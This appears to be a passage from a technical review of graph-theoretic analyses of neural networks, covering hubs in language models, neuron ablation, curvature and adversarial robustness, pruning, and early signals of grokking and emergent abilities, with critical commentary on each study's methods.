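*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper about applying neuroscience measures to transformers, suggests using the rich club to look for redundancy among important attention heads. It adds that researchers would have to state how they define degree and compare their results with a degree-preserving null model. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* comes closest to such a study. It builds graphs of features that are active together in two of Google's Gemma 3 models. The four properties it reports, all also found in the brain's cortex, include small-world structure, modules and hubs, but not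 a rich club.

Researchers have found hubs in several kinds of trained network. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (2017) reports that when training can rewire a sparse network, a few neurons often end up with far more connections than the rest. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) found a similarly uneven distribution in the weights of a brain-inspired language model, and *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found one in the correlation graphs of small digit classifiers.

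An uneven degree distribution does not determine whether hubs are linked to one another. In 12 of the 54 graphs with the same degrees as the two triangles, the two hubs are not linked.

Measuring a rich club in a neural network would also need a suitable null model. In a plain feedforward weight graph, neurons in the same layer cannot link, so rewiring would have to swap edges only within a single layer of weights. Functional graphs again pose a problem because strong correlations tend to form triangles. Hubs correlate with many of the same neurons and therefore often with one another, so a functional graph could appear to have a rich club even if training had not organized the hubs in any special way.

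In brains, the rich club carries many of the links between modules. By contrast, in the study discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues found that the most important attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B connect mostly within their own community.

### Disabling the most connected neurons

Zheng and colleagues have the most direct evidence that language models depend on hubs, though they did not measure a rich club. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they averaged each model's correlation graphs over all their texts and picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were also hubs in the graph of every text. In the smaller model, whose layers have 896 neurons, two random sets of 50 would share only about three.

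They call this stable set a default network, after a set of brain regions that is active in many situations. The rest of the graph is also fairly stable. When they averaged the graphs for exam questions in each of ten subjects, the averages for every pair of subjects had a correlation above 0.9.

They then disabled 1% of the neurons in the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models by setting their activations to zero on every token. The models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Disabling random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while disabling the neurons with the highest activation or the highest degree reduced it by at least 20%. Disabling the highest-degree neurons always caused the larger loss, which rose from 45.4% in the smallest model to 69.8% in the largest. Disabling hubs also did the most damage in models that count objects in images.

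The rise with model size probably reflects the larger models' higher starting scores rather than a greater reliance on hubs. The smallest model normally scores about 47% on MMLU and the largest about 80%. If the losses are shares of those scores, both models fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

### Masking groups of neurons that act together

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, disabled groups of neurons instead of hubs. They identified the groups with independent component analysis, a method used in brain imaging to separate a mixture of signals into statistically independent sources. Each group, called a functional network, consists of the neurons that one source affects most.

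In GPT-2, they found ten such networks, which together contain less than 2% of the 9,216 neurons they studied. The table shows accuracy on some of their language tasks after fine-tuning the model for each one.

| Task | Nothing masked | 15% of neurons masked at random | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
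| Matching questions with answers (QNLI) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

Some networks mattered more than others. On AG News, masking one network of 15 neurons reduced accuracy by 18.6 percentage points, while masking another of the same size reduced it by 1.3. For six of the ten networks, masking changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points. Belonging to a group of neurons that act together therefore does not by itself make a neuron critical.

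Masking ten networks had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, which followed written instructions without fine-tuning. Qwen's accuracy on film reviews fell from 84.4% to zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers. This looks like a general breakdown. Liu and colleagues report no random-masking results for these two models.

They also did the reverse, masking every neuron outside the functional networks. Dividing GPT-2's activity into more networks let them keep more neurons. When they kept 1,606 neurons, or 17%, accuracy on AG News was the same as in the full model. This suggests that a minority of neurons is enough for a narrow task, though they do not compare the result with keeping 1,606 random neurons.

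These functional networks were less stable than Zheng and colleagues' hubs. Liu and colleagues counted two networks as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons. By this lenient standard, GPT-2's networks often recurred in new texts, but ChatGLM3-6B's almost never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions among more than the ten networks extracted from each text.

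### Connections or very large activations?

Both studies may have found neurons that matter because their activations are large. In language models, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they occur at a single token position, often the first, and hardly change between texts. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to one channel whose position is fixed in each model.

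A massive activation can turn a neuron into a hub. Suppose two neurons have unrelated activations of about 1 on most of a text's 256 tokens, but on the first token one has an activation of 1,000 and the other 20. Their correlation is 0.78, and nearly all of it comes from the first token. If many neurons have unusual values on that token, the neuron with the massive activation will correlate strongly with all of them.

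This could also explain why the hubs are so stable. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that tokens with massive activations have very similar hidden states across different texts. Zheng and colleagues' correlations include the first token, so recalculating them without it would show how many hubs remain.

If setting a neuron with a massive activation to zero damages a model, that is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron's changing activity or its correlations with other neurons. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which setting massive activations to zero severely damaged a model, but setting them to their average across texts had almost no effect. The model apparently needs them as constants. Setting a neuron to zero also changes it far more if it has a massive activation than if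 it is usually near zero.

Liu and colleagues' method has a similar bias. It appears to measure each source's effect in the units of the neurons' outputs, so neurons with highly variable outputs are more likely to be included in a functional network. Liu and colleagues compared the neurons in these networks only with random ones, not with others whose outputs vary as much.

Zheng and colleagues compared disabling the most connected neurons with disabling those with the highest activation, and the former did more damage in all five models. In the largest model, they report that the performance loss was over 95.5% greater, which implies that disabling the neurons with the highest activation caused a loss of about 36%. This is the best evidence that connectivity matters beyond activation size.

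But the result depends on how Zheng and colleagues ranked neurons by activation. If they used the average over all tokens, a neuron with an activation of 1,000 on one token and 1 on the other 255 would average about 5. It would rank below a neuron with a steady activation of 6, even though only the first neuron has a massive activation. Ranking by correlation might then find massive activations better than ranking by activation. The two groups of neurons may also overlap, and they do not report by how much.

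Their pruning experiment gives some further evidence that connectivity matters. When they disabled the 25% of neurons with the lowest degree in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still scored over 51% on MMLU, compared with 30% when they chose the neurons with Wanda, which uses activations. But Wanda was designed to remove individual weights, so it may be a poor way to choose whole neurons.

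A better test would compare hubs with less connected neurons whose average and maximum activations across tokens are just as large. It would disable each neuron by setting its activation to its usual value at that position in the text, instead of to zero. If disabling the hubs still did more damage, activation size could not explain the difference.

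## Do graph measures predict robustness?

Robustness can mean three things, and a network can be robust in one sense but fragile in another. A network has adversarial robustness if it still gives the right answer after someone makes tiny changes to the input designed to fool it. It is robust to shifted data if it still works well on inputs that have changed naturally, such as blurry photographs or photographs from a new source. It is robust to damage if it keeps working after losing some of its neurons or connections. Language models are not robust to damage when the lost parts are their hubs.

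In graph theory, a robust graph is usually one that stays connected when edges are removed. Several studies examine whether such graphs also help a neural network withstand altered inputs. The best results so far come from comparing different inputs to the same network, where graphs of its activity can help distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. There is much less evidence that a graph measure can predict which of two networks is more robust.

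### Curvature and bottlenecks

Many of these studies use Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two nodes that share an edge. For an edge between $u$ and $v$, imagine spreading a pile of sand evenly over $u$'s neighbours and then moving it onto $v$'s neighbours with as little carrying as possible. If $W$ is the average distance the sand travels and $d$ is the length of the edge, the curvature is

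$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W}{d}$$

Curvature tends to be positive when the two nodes share neighbours, because sand on a shared neighbour can stay where it is. It is negative at bottlenecks, where the sand has to travel further than the length of the edge.

In the two joined triangles, A's neighbours are B and C, and B's neighbours are A and C. Half of the sand stays on C and the other half moves one step from B to A. The average distance is 0.5, so the edge A–B has a curvature of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the bridge C–D, the sand starts on A, B and D and must end on C, E and F. The plan with the shortest average distance moves a third of the sand from A to C (one step), a third from D to F (one step) and a third from B to E (three steps). The average is 5/3, so the curvature is 1 − 5/3 ≈ −0.67.

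In a plain feedforward weight graph, two connected neurons never share a neighbour, so curvature cannot be positive if all edges have the same length. Researchers can avoid this by setting the length of each edge to $1/|w|$, which makes strong connections short. But curvature then also depends on the size of the weights, so they need to check that it predicts robustness better than weight size alone.

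### Do some wiring patterns resist attacks?

In *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks*, Waqas, Farooq and colleagues (2022) looked for graph measures that predict robustness before training. They built several image classifiers from each of 54 relational graphs, the kind You and colleagues had used to study accuracy on ordinary images. They tested the trained networks on images with random noise and on three adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly in small steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that causes a mistake.

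Their main measure is topological entropy, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. They also used curvature, but the article's detailed results are for entropy. The case for either measure is partly an analogy with physical systems that return to equilibrium after a disturbance. An earlier study of brain networks, *Network curvature as a hallmark of brain structural connectivity* (Farooq, Chen and colleagues, 2019), called the link between curvature and robustness "not a theorem, but a useful analogy".

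On ImageNet, ResNet-18 networks with higher entropy were more accurate under every attack and type of noise. The correlation was 0.69 for PGD and 0.85 for CW. But the differences in accuracy were small. Accuracy under PGD averaged 22.8% with a spread of 1.4 percentage points, so an entropy one standard deviation higher corresponds to accuracy about 1 point higher.

Entropy also had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on unaltered images, and Waqas and colleagues did not control for that accuracy. This could explain the whole PGD result if networks that do well on unaltered images also do well under PGD. It cannot explain the CW result, because these figures imply a partial correlation of at least 0.64 between entropy and accuracy under CW, however closely the two kinds of accuracy are related.

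Density is a more likely explanation. The largest eigenvalue is closely tied to the average degree and is never below it. The complete graph with 64 nodes has an entropy of log 63, or 4.1. High entropy therefore mostly means many edges, and the reported correlations don't separate the effect of entropy from that of density. The article doesn't say whether the sparser networks had wider layers to compensate, as in You and colleagues' experiments. If their layers were not wider, the networks with higher entropy also had more weights.

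The result was much weaker for an eight-layer convolutional network on simpler images:

| Network and data | Correlation under PGD | Correlation under CW | Largest pixel change in PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Not significant | Negative | 0.008 |

Waqas and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts robustness better on more complex tasks. But the ImageNet test used a different network and a PGD attack eight times weaker than the one on the CIFAR datasets. A weaker attack leaves accuracy closer to its level without an attack, which entropy already predicts. Using attacks that reduce accuracy by the same proportion on every dataset would show whether complexity matters.

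The attacks used each network's own weights, which makes them a fairly demanding test. Entropy only helps to choose the network's design and isn't used to classify images, so an attacker could gain little by targeting it directly.

### Bottlenecks that depend on the image

Curvature can also describe how a trained network handles a single image. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* that a network is easier to fool when it relies heavily on a few bottleneck connections. They built a separate graph for each image by removing the outgoing connections of inactive neurons, ignoring negative weights, and shrinking the positive weights so that each neuron's total input stayed the same. They call the curvature of the resulting edges neural Ricci curvature.

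They trained small networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 15 to 25 neurons. Some were trained normally, some with weight decay (an L2 penalty), and some with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. They also trained one convolutional network normally. They then used the PGD attack to find images whose classification withstood changes of different sizes. In the table, a higher curvature score means more edges with negative curvature.

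| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack (0.1) | Score, images that withstand 0.03 | Score, images that withstand 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Normal | 0.5% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Two layers | Weight decay | 17.5% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Two layers | Adversarial | 68.5% | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Four layers | Normal | 0.7% | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Four layers | Weight decay | 10.9% | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Four layers | Adversarial | 69.2% | 1.55 | 1.55 |
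| Convolutional | Normal | 40.9% | 3.60 | 3.73 |

In the four fully connected networks without adversarial training, images that withstood larger changes had fewer negative edges. This comparison holds clean accuracy, model size and training method fixed because it compares images within the same network. But the trend is nearly absent in the adversarially trained networks and slightly reversed in the convolutional one. It also depends on few images in the normally trained networks, since 0.5% of the 10,000 test images is only 50.

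Comparing networks gives the opposite result. Adversarial training made the networks far more robust, yet their graphs had more negatively curved edges. Tan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more robust networks have fewer such edges. They suggest penalizing negative curvature during training, but their table gives little reason to expect the penalty to work.

They also do not compare curvature with the network's confidence in its answer. An image that the network classifies by a wide margin is usually harder to attack, and measuring that margin does not require a graph. They also do not test an attack that tries to keep curvature normal while changing the answer.

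### Detecting adversarial inputs

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, used graphs to detect adversarial attacks. They hypothesized that ordinary inputs mostly use a small set of well-trained connections, while adversarial inputs also use "under-optimized edges", which they define as the connections whose weights grew least in absolute value during training.

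For each input, they built a graph of these edges. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight times the activation passing through it. A connection with weight 0.1 therefore has strength 0.2 when the activation is 2 and strength 0 when the neuron is inactive. They applied persistent homology to the graph and gave the results to a classifier trained only on ordinary inputs, without examples of the attacks it was later tested on.

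They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.873 for PGD attacks on a ResNet trained on images of house numbers. A detector based on how an input's neighbours are arranged in the network's internal representation (local intrinsic dimensionality) scored 0.776, and one based on the distance to each class's average representation (Mahalanobis distance) scored 0.712.

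The advantage depended on the dataset and the attack. On CIFAR-10, the methods performed about equally well. On CIFAR-100, persistent homology was better at detecting PGD, but neither it nor local intrinsic dimensionality was good at detecting CW or an attack that uses only the network's outputs. Goibert and colleagues also tuned their method for each attack on CIFAR-100, which a defender could not do for an unknown attack.

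They tested several simpler explanations. A detector that used edge strengths directly, without persistent homology, was competitive with the two existing methods on small networks but not on larger ones. On CIFAR-10, neglected edges gave better detection than well-trained ones, which supports the hypothesis, although well-trained edges also carried some information.

The ordinary and adversarial inputs go through the same network, as in the comparison of images by Tan and colleagues, so clean accuracy, size and training method cannot explain the difference. Detection also worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on normal ones. But a detectable difference between inputs does not show that neglected edges make a network vulnerable. In a more direct test, removing about 67% of these edges from a small MNIST network seemed to improve accuracy under PGD attacks, but this was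 one small experiment, and Goibert and colleagues leave the link between pruning and robustness to future work.

More importantly, their attacks were designed to fool the classifier but not to evade the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten earlier detection methods in 2017, so good results against such attacks are weak evidence of security. An attacker who knew which edges the detector uses could penalize unusual activity on those edges while searching for an input change that fools the classifier. Until someone tries this, the AUC figures apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

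Later work has extended the approach. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses activation graphs to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such graphs miss interactions between distant layers because they link only adjacent ones. It instead studies how examples are arranged within a layer. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) compares 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial activation samples from language models. It plots each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in another and applies persistent homology to the resulting points. In 2025 or 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the main results of Waqas, Tan or Goibert and their colleagues.

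### Graphs of examples and shifted data

A graph can also describe how a network arranges its inputs. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) build a graph whose nodes are images rather than neurons. They join two images of the same class if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. High average curvature in this graph means that neighbouring images have similar neighbourhoods.

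They built these graphs from CIFAR-10 images for a series of checkpoints of a ResNet-18, then measured each checkpoint's accuracy on shifted data, such as newly collected or corrupted images. They compared curvature with other measures, including a spectral score defined as the logarithm of the product of the normalized Laplacian's nonzero eigenvalues.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy on shifted data |
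|---|---|
| Unevenness of the representations across directions (anisotropy) | 0.93 |
| Average length of the representations (feature norm) | −0.91 |
| Spectral score | −0.88 |
| Total lifetime of components (persistent homology) | −0.70 |
| Curvature | 0.68 |

Two simple statistics that need no graph had the strongest correlations. The correlations for curvature and the spectral score collapsed or changed sign when Hazratian and Zia shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs while preserving node degrees. So the arrangement of the edges matters, but that does not make it more informative than the simpler statistics.

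Training time could explain all of these correlations. Checkpoints from one run share the same model size and training method, but accuracy on both clean and shifted data normally rises during training. Hazratian and Zia did not compare their measures with clean accuracy or the number of training steps.

The study tried using the spectral score and curvature to choose a checkpoint. The last checkpoint was the best, with 89.75% accuracy on shifted data. Selecting by the spectral score gave this checkpoint, but so would always using the last one. Selecting by curvature gave a checkpoint from less than a third of the way through training, with 71.25% accuracy. Combining the two measures gave one with 86.25%.

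Curvature did better on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, where its correlation with accuracy was 0.85, compared with −0.77 for the spectral score. All three selection rules chose checkpoints with accuracy within 0.6 percentage points of the best checkpoint's 33.0%. Curvature also depends on $k$, the maximum number of neighbours each image can have. In one test, average curvature was 0.04 with $k = 5$ and −0.11 with $k = 10$, so its sign means little by itself.

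These shifts are natural, and the study does not address attacks designed around the measure. A useful next test would compare fully trained networks with the same accuracy on clean data but different accuracy on shifted data.

### Damage to the network itself

Networks can lose most of their connections with little loss of accuracy if those connections are weak. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, trained networks with three layers of 1,000 neurons and 1% of the possible connections in those layers. When they removed the weakest connections first, accuracy often fell only slightly even after 80% were gone. When they removed the strongest first, accuracy reached its minimum after between 1% and 10% were gone.

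The study also compared two ways of adding connections during training: at random, or where the existing graph predicts they belong. Both methods gave networks of the same size and density, with nearly the same final accuracy, so the comparison is well controlled. The randomly rewired networks withstood the loss of weak connections better on all four datasets, while the networks rewired by prediction withstood random losses slightly better on three.

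Sulyok and colleagues attribute these differences to the sizes of the weights. Random rewiring produced more medium-to-large weights, so more strong connections remained after the weak ones were gone. They did not test whether clustering, path length or another graph measure adds to this explanation.

Curvature may identify important connections better than weight size does. Tan, Sia and colleagues (2026) removed connections from trained image classifiers in order of curvature in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature*, a follow-up to their earlier work. Removing the connections with the most negative curvature first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing most of the positive ones barely affected it. For a given amount of pruning, pruning by curvature usually preserved accuracy better than pruning by weight size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the two were about equal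 on MNIST. Strong weight decay reduced the difference.

This is evidence about which connections a network needs, but it doesn't establish which networks tolerate damage best. It also makes the earlier proposal to penalize negative curvature seem riskier, because the edges that supposedly make a network vulnerable are also the ones its accuracy depends on.

Much of the benefit came from including the network's activations, since a version of curvature based only on the weights did considerably worse. Tan and colleagues did not compare their method with Wanda, which combines weights and activations without a graph. That comparison would matter because curvature took about 1,060 seconds to calculate for each example on a CIFAR-10 network, while ranking the weights by size took 0.01 seconds in total.

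## Do graph measures change before a sudden gain in ability?

Neural networks sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and a measure that changed beforehand could give developers a warning. No graph measure appears to have done this for a large model. In small networks that learn arithmetic, a topological measure changes clearly, but either at about the same time as test accuracy jumps or roughly 1,000 training steps later. Some measures that don't use a graph change earlier, but their lead times depend heavily on how researchers define the jump.

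### Jumps and forecasts

A jump is a sharp rise in a score as training continues or as models get larger. Some jumps come from the way the score is calculated. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors on different tokens are independent. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 35%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent jumps in language models come largely from such metrics, and that they disappear when the score gives partial credit.

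Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, reply that a smooth metric can also be a bad one. For example, a metric that compares answers to 10 + 11 digit by digit gives 22 and 11 the same score, even though 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. The researchers call an ability emergent only if performance on several tasks improves sharply at the same time, when the network learns some structure in the data that those tasks rely on.

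A graph measure can forecast a jump in ability only if it changes first. If it changes at the same time, it can help explain the jump, and if it changes later, the change may be a consequence of the jump. The lead time is the training step at which the ability score crosses a threshold minus the step at which the measure crosses its own, so it depends on both thresholds. Researchers also need to count false alarms, because a signal that appears in every training run can't identify the runs that will jump.

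### Percolation in the training data

Lubana and colleagues use a graph to predict how the timing of a sudden gain in ability depends on the data. Their graph describes the training data and the task, not the network's weights. One side contains entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and the other contains properties, such as "tall" and "walks". An edge connects an entity to a property if the data contain that pair. If the data mention tall men, tall lawyers and walking men, a path leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "walks", so a network could infer that lawyers walk without seeing an example.

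When the graph has few edges, it consists of many small components. Around a critical number of edges, these merge into one component that contains a large share of the nodes. This abrupt change is called percolation. Suppose there are $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties, and each possible edge is present with probability $p$. An entity then has about $p|K|$ properties, and each of those leads to about $p|E|$ other entities. Two steps through the graph therefore multiply the number of entities reached by $p^2|E||K|$. A large component can form once this product exceeds 1, which gives a critical probability and a critical number of edges of

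$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}, \qquad m_c = p_c\,|E||K| = \sqrt{|E||K|}$$

The critical number of edges is proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so having four times as many properties doubles it. Because the network sees more pairs as training continues, the jump should come at a training step proportional to the same square root.

The prediction was tested on a small transformer trained on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Each entity could have 15% of the properties in its class. Every batch contained newly generated sentences, so the network could not first memorize a fixed training set, as networks do in grokking.

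The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. After about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together. It remained poor at matching entities with descriptive properties until about 10,000 steps, when its accuracy started to climb towards 30–35%. Memorizing pairs alone could have given at most 20%, so the network must have been inferring some pairs it had not seen.

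When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, this transition shifted in proportion to the square root of that number, as predicted. The transition in the network's ability to unscramble descriptive sentences shifted with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They can't yet explain this.

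The model is also better at predicting how the transition scales than when it occurs. The formula gives a critical number of about 4,000 pairs for the main experiment, but the network had probably seen far more than that by step 10,000. It may need to see each pair many times. Applying the approach to a real language model would require knowing which concepts its training text connects and which abilities depend on those connections. Lubana and colleagues leave this to future work.

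### Multifractal analysis of Pythia checkpoints

Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, build a graph from the network's own weights, which they call a neuron interaction network. An edge with weight $w$ has length $1/|w|$, and the distance between two neurons is the length of the shortest route plus a penalty for the number of steps. To limit computation, they sample 64 neurons per layer, and they average the results over ten samples.

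They then count how many neurons lie within a distance $r$ of each neuron. If the count grows in proportion to $r^D$, the exponent $D$ is called the fractal dimension. Doubling the distance would multiply the count by 4 if $D$ is 2, and by 8 if $D$ is 3. A network is multifractal if a single exponent can't describe all its neighbourhoods. To find the range of exponents, Xiao and colleagues calculate

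$$\sum_i p_i(r)^q \propto \left(\frac{r}{d}\right)^{\tau(q)}, \qquad \alpha(q) = \frac{d\tau}{dq}$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the share of neuron $i$'s neighbours within distance $r$, and $d$ is the largest distance considered. Large values of $q$ give more weight to neurons that have most of their neighbours close by. Varying $q$ produces a spectrum showing the exponents $\alpha$ and how common each one is.

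The width of the spectrum, $w$, is the difference between the largest and smallest exponents. A wide spectrum means that neurons have varied patterns of connection. The position of its peak, $\alpha_0$, is the most common exponent, and Xiao and colleagues interpret a lower value as a more regular network. They combine the two into a "degree of emergence" at training step $t$:

$$E = \frac{w(t)}{w(0)}\,\log\frac{\alpha_0(0)}{\alpha_0(t)}$$

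This is 0 at the start of training. If the width grows by half and $\alpha_0$ falls from 2.0 to 1.6, $E$ is about 0.33.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The spectrum generally widened during training, and in models with more than 100 million weights its peak also moved left until about step 35,000. In the 14-million-weight model the peak moved slightly right, and in the 31-million-weight model it soon stopped moving left. The researchers left these two models out of later comparisons with performance because, in their view, the two do not self-organize in the required way.

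In the larger models, $E$ rose along with accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can complete a passage using its wider context, and on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. All three rose quickly until about step 15,000 and more slowly until about step 40,000. The study does not show that $E$ rose first, and it mentions forecasting only as a possible future use. Both accuracy scores rose early and then levelled off, so they are a weak test of whether $E$ can predict a jump after a long plateau.

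Training time could also explain this match, as it could for the small-world index that Huang and colleagues measured across Pythia checkpoints. Accuracy on two other benchmarks fluctuated during training. Xiao and colleagues take these fluctuations as a sign that the two benchmarks are of limited use, but they also mean that $E$ matches some scores much better than others.

The overall size of the weights may also affect the spectrum. Doubling every weight halves the length of every edge but leaves the penalty for extra steps unchanged, so the distances change. Comparing $E$ with the variance of the weights, as Girrbach and colleagues did for neural persistence, would show how much information the spectrum adds.

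### Loops that appear during grokking

Grokking is a clearer example of a sudden gain. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers and feedforward networks to add two numbers modulo 113, 149 or 197. Addition modulo 197 wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 196 + 1 gives 0. The networks were trained on 20% to 30% of all possible pairs and soon memorized them, but learned to add the remaining pairs only much later.

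Each network stores every number as an embedding, a list of 128 values that it adjusts during training. Tang and colleagues applied persistent homology to the distances between these embeddings, so the nodes are the numbers to be added, not neurons. If the embeddings form a ring, the method should find one loop that lasts much longer than the others.

In transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the longest loop's lifetime stayed around 0.08 during memorization and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when test accuracy jumped. In the feedforward networks, it rose to between 0.29 and 0.35. Training time alone can't explain the rise, which came later when transformers generalized later. They generalized at around step 15,000 to 20,000 with 30% of the pairs available for training, and at around step 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%.

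The signature also disappeared when grokking failed. Transformers still grokked with up to 10% of the training labels shuffled, and the longest loop in the embeddings correlated with test accuracy (rank correlation 0.69 to 0.80). With 20% shuffled, they did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. It would have fallen somewhat anyway, because test accuracy barely changes in a network that never generalizes. But the loop also became less pronounced as more labels were shuffled, which is better evidence that it accompanies generalization.

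However, the topological measures changed too late to forecast the gain in accuracy. Tang and colleagues compared changes in test accuracy with changes in these measures at different time shifts. In transformers, the changes matched best when topology lagged accuracy by about 1,000 steps. In feedforward networks, the two changed at about the same time. They saved checkpoints only every 500 steps, so the transformer lag is just two checkpoints long, but a lag in this direction can't provide an early warning.

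The MNIST results were weaker and harder to interpret. The longest loop grew gradually and noisily, and no loop clearly stood out. The total lifetime of all loops peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then fell. Handwritten digits have no simple ring structure for a network to learn, so a measure that works because the task has one may not be useful on other tasks.

### Signals that change earlier

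One rival measure is based on how well a network separates classes. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) divides the average squared distance between class centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own class centre, using held-out examples and the network's second-to-last layer. Golwala treats a rise in this ratio to 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 as a warning of grokking, and dates grokking itself to the first checkpoint with over 95% test accuracy.

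In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 950 steps before grokking on average, with a standard deviation of 250. Grokking itself came between steps 4,200 and 5,900. The lead varied much more across tasks and amounts of training data, with one run for each condition:

| Condition | Alarm | Grokking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 97 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |
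| Modular arithmetic, 20% of pairs in training | 12,400 | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| Modular arithmetic, 30% | 3,300 | 3,800 | 500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 40% | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| Modular arithmetic, 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

Golwala suggests that the warning's lead time disappears with more training data because the network reorganizes and generalizes at almost the same time. But the method can't give a warning before step 3,000, when it measures its baseline, and these two networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so it had almost no chance to give one in advance.

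Test accuracy might have given a similar warning. In another five runs, 200 steps after the alarm, it was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Measuring class separation requires labelled held-out examples, which can also be used to measure test accuracy. A fairer comparison would set a second alarm for when test accuracy reaches a low threshold, such as 5%, and see which alarm came first.

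A second signal comes from the loss landscape, which describes how a network's error depends on its weights. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updates the network on one batch of examples and then another, and repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the resulting weights, the commutator defect is

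$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches and $\eta$ is the step size. The defect is zero if the order makes no difference, and large when one update strongly changes the effect of the other. The alarm goes off when it is above 20 and more than ten times its early level.

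Xu tested this on translating commands into actions (the SCAN benchmark) and on tracking how deeply brackets are nested (Dyck). The alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking on SCAN and 200 to 65,000 steps before it on Dyck. One SCAN run grokked without an alarm. Lower learning rates gave longer lead times, and on SCAN the lead time grew roughly as the grokking time to the power of 1.18.

This relationship cannot be used to predict when the jump will happen. On SCAN, the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to grokking, so it must grow with the grokking time. Two runs with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later.

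The lead also depends on how grokking is defined. Xu usually requires at least 98% test accuracy at three consecutive measurements. One Dyck run first reached 98% at step 900, when its alarm also fired, but its accuracy then fluctuated and did not meet the full criterion until step 11,900. Its reported lead is 11,000 steps, but it would be zero if grokking were dated to the first time accuracy reached 98%. Another Dyck run has a lead of 2,700 steps under the usual definition and 400 steps in a separate analysis that uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%.

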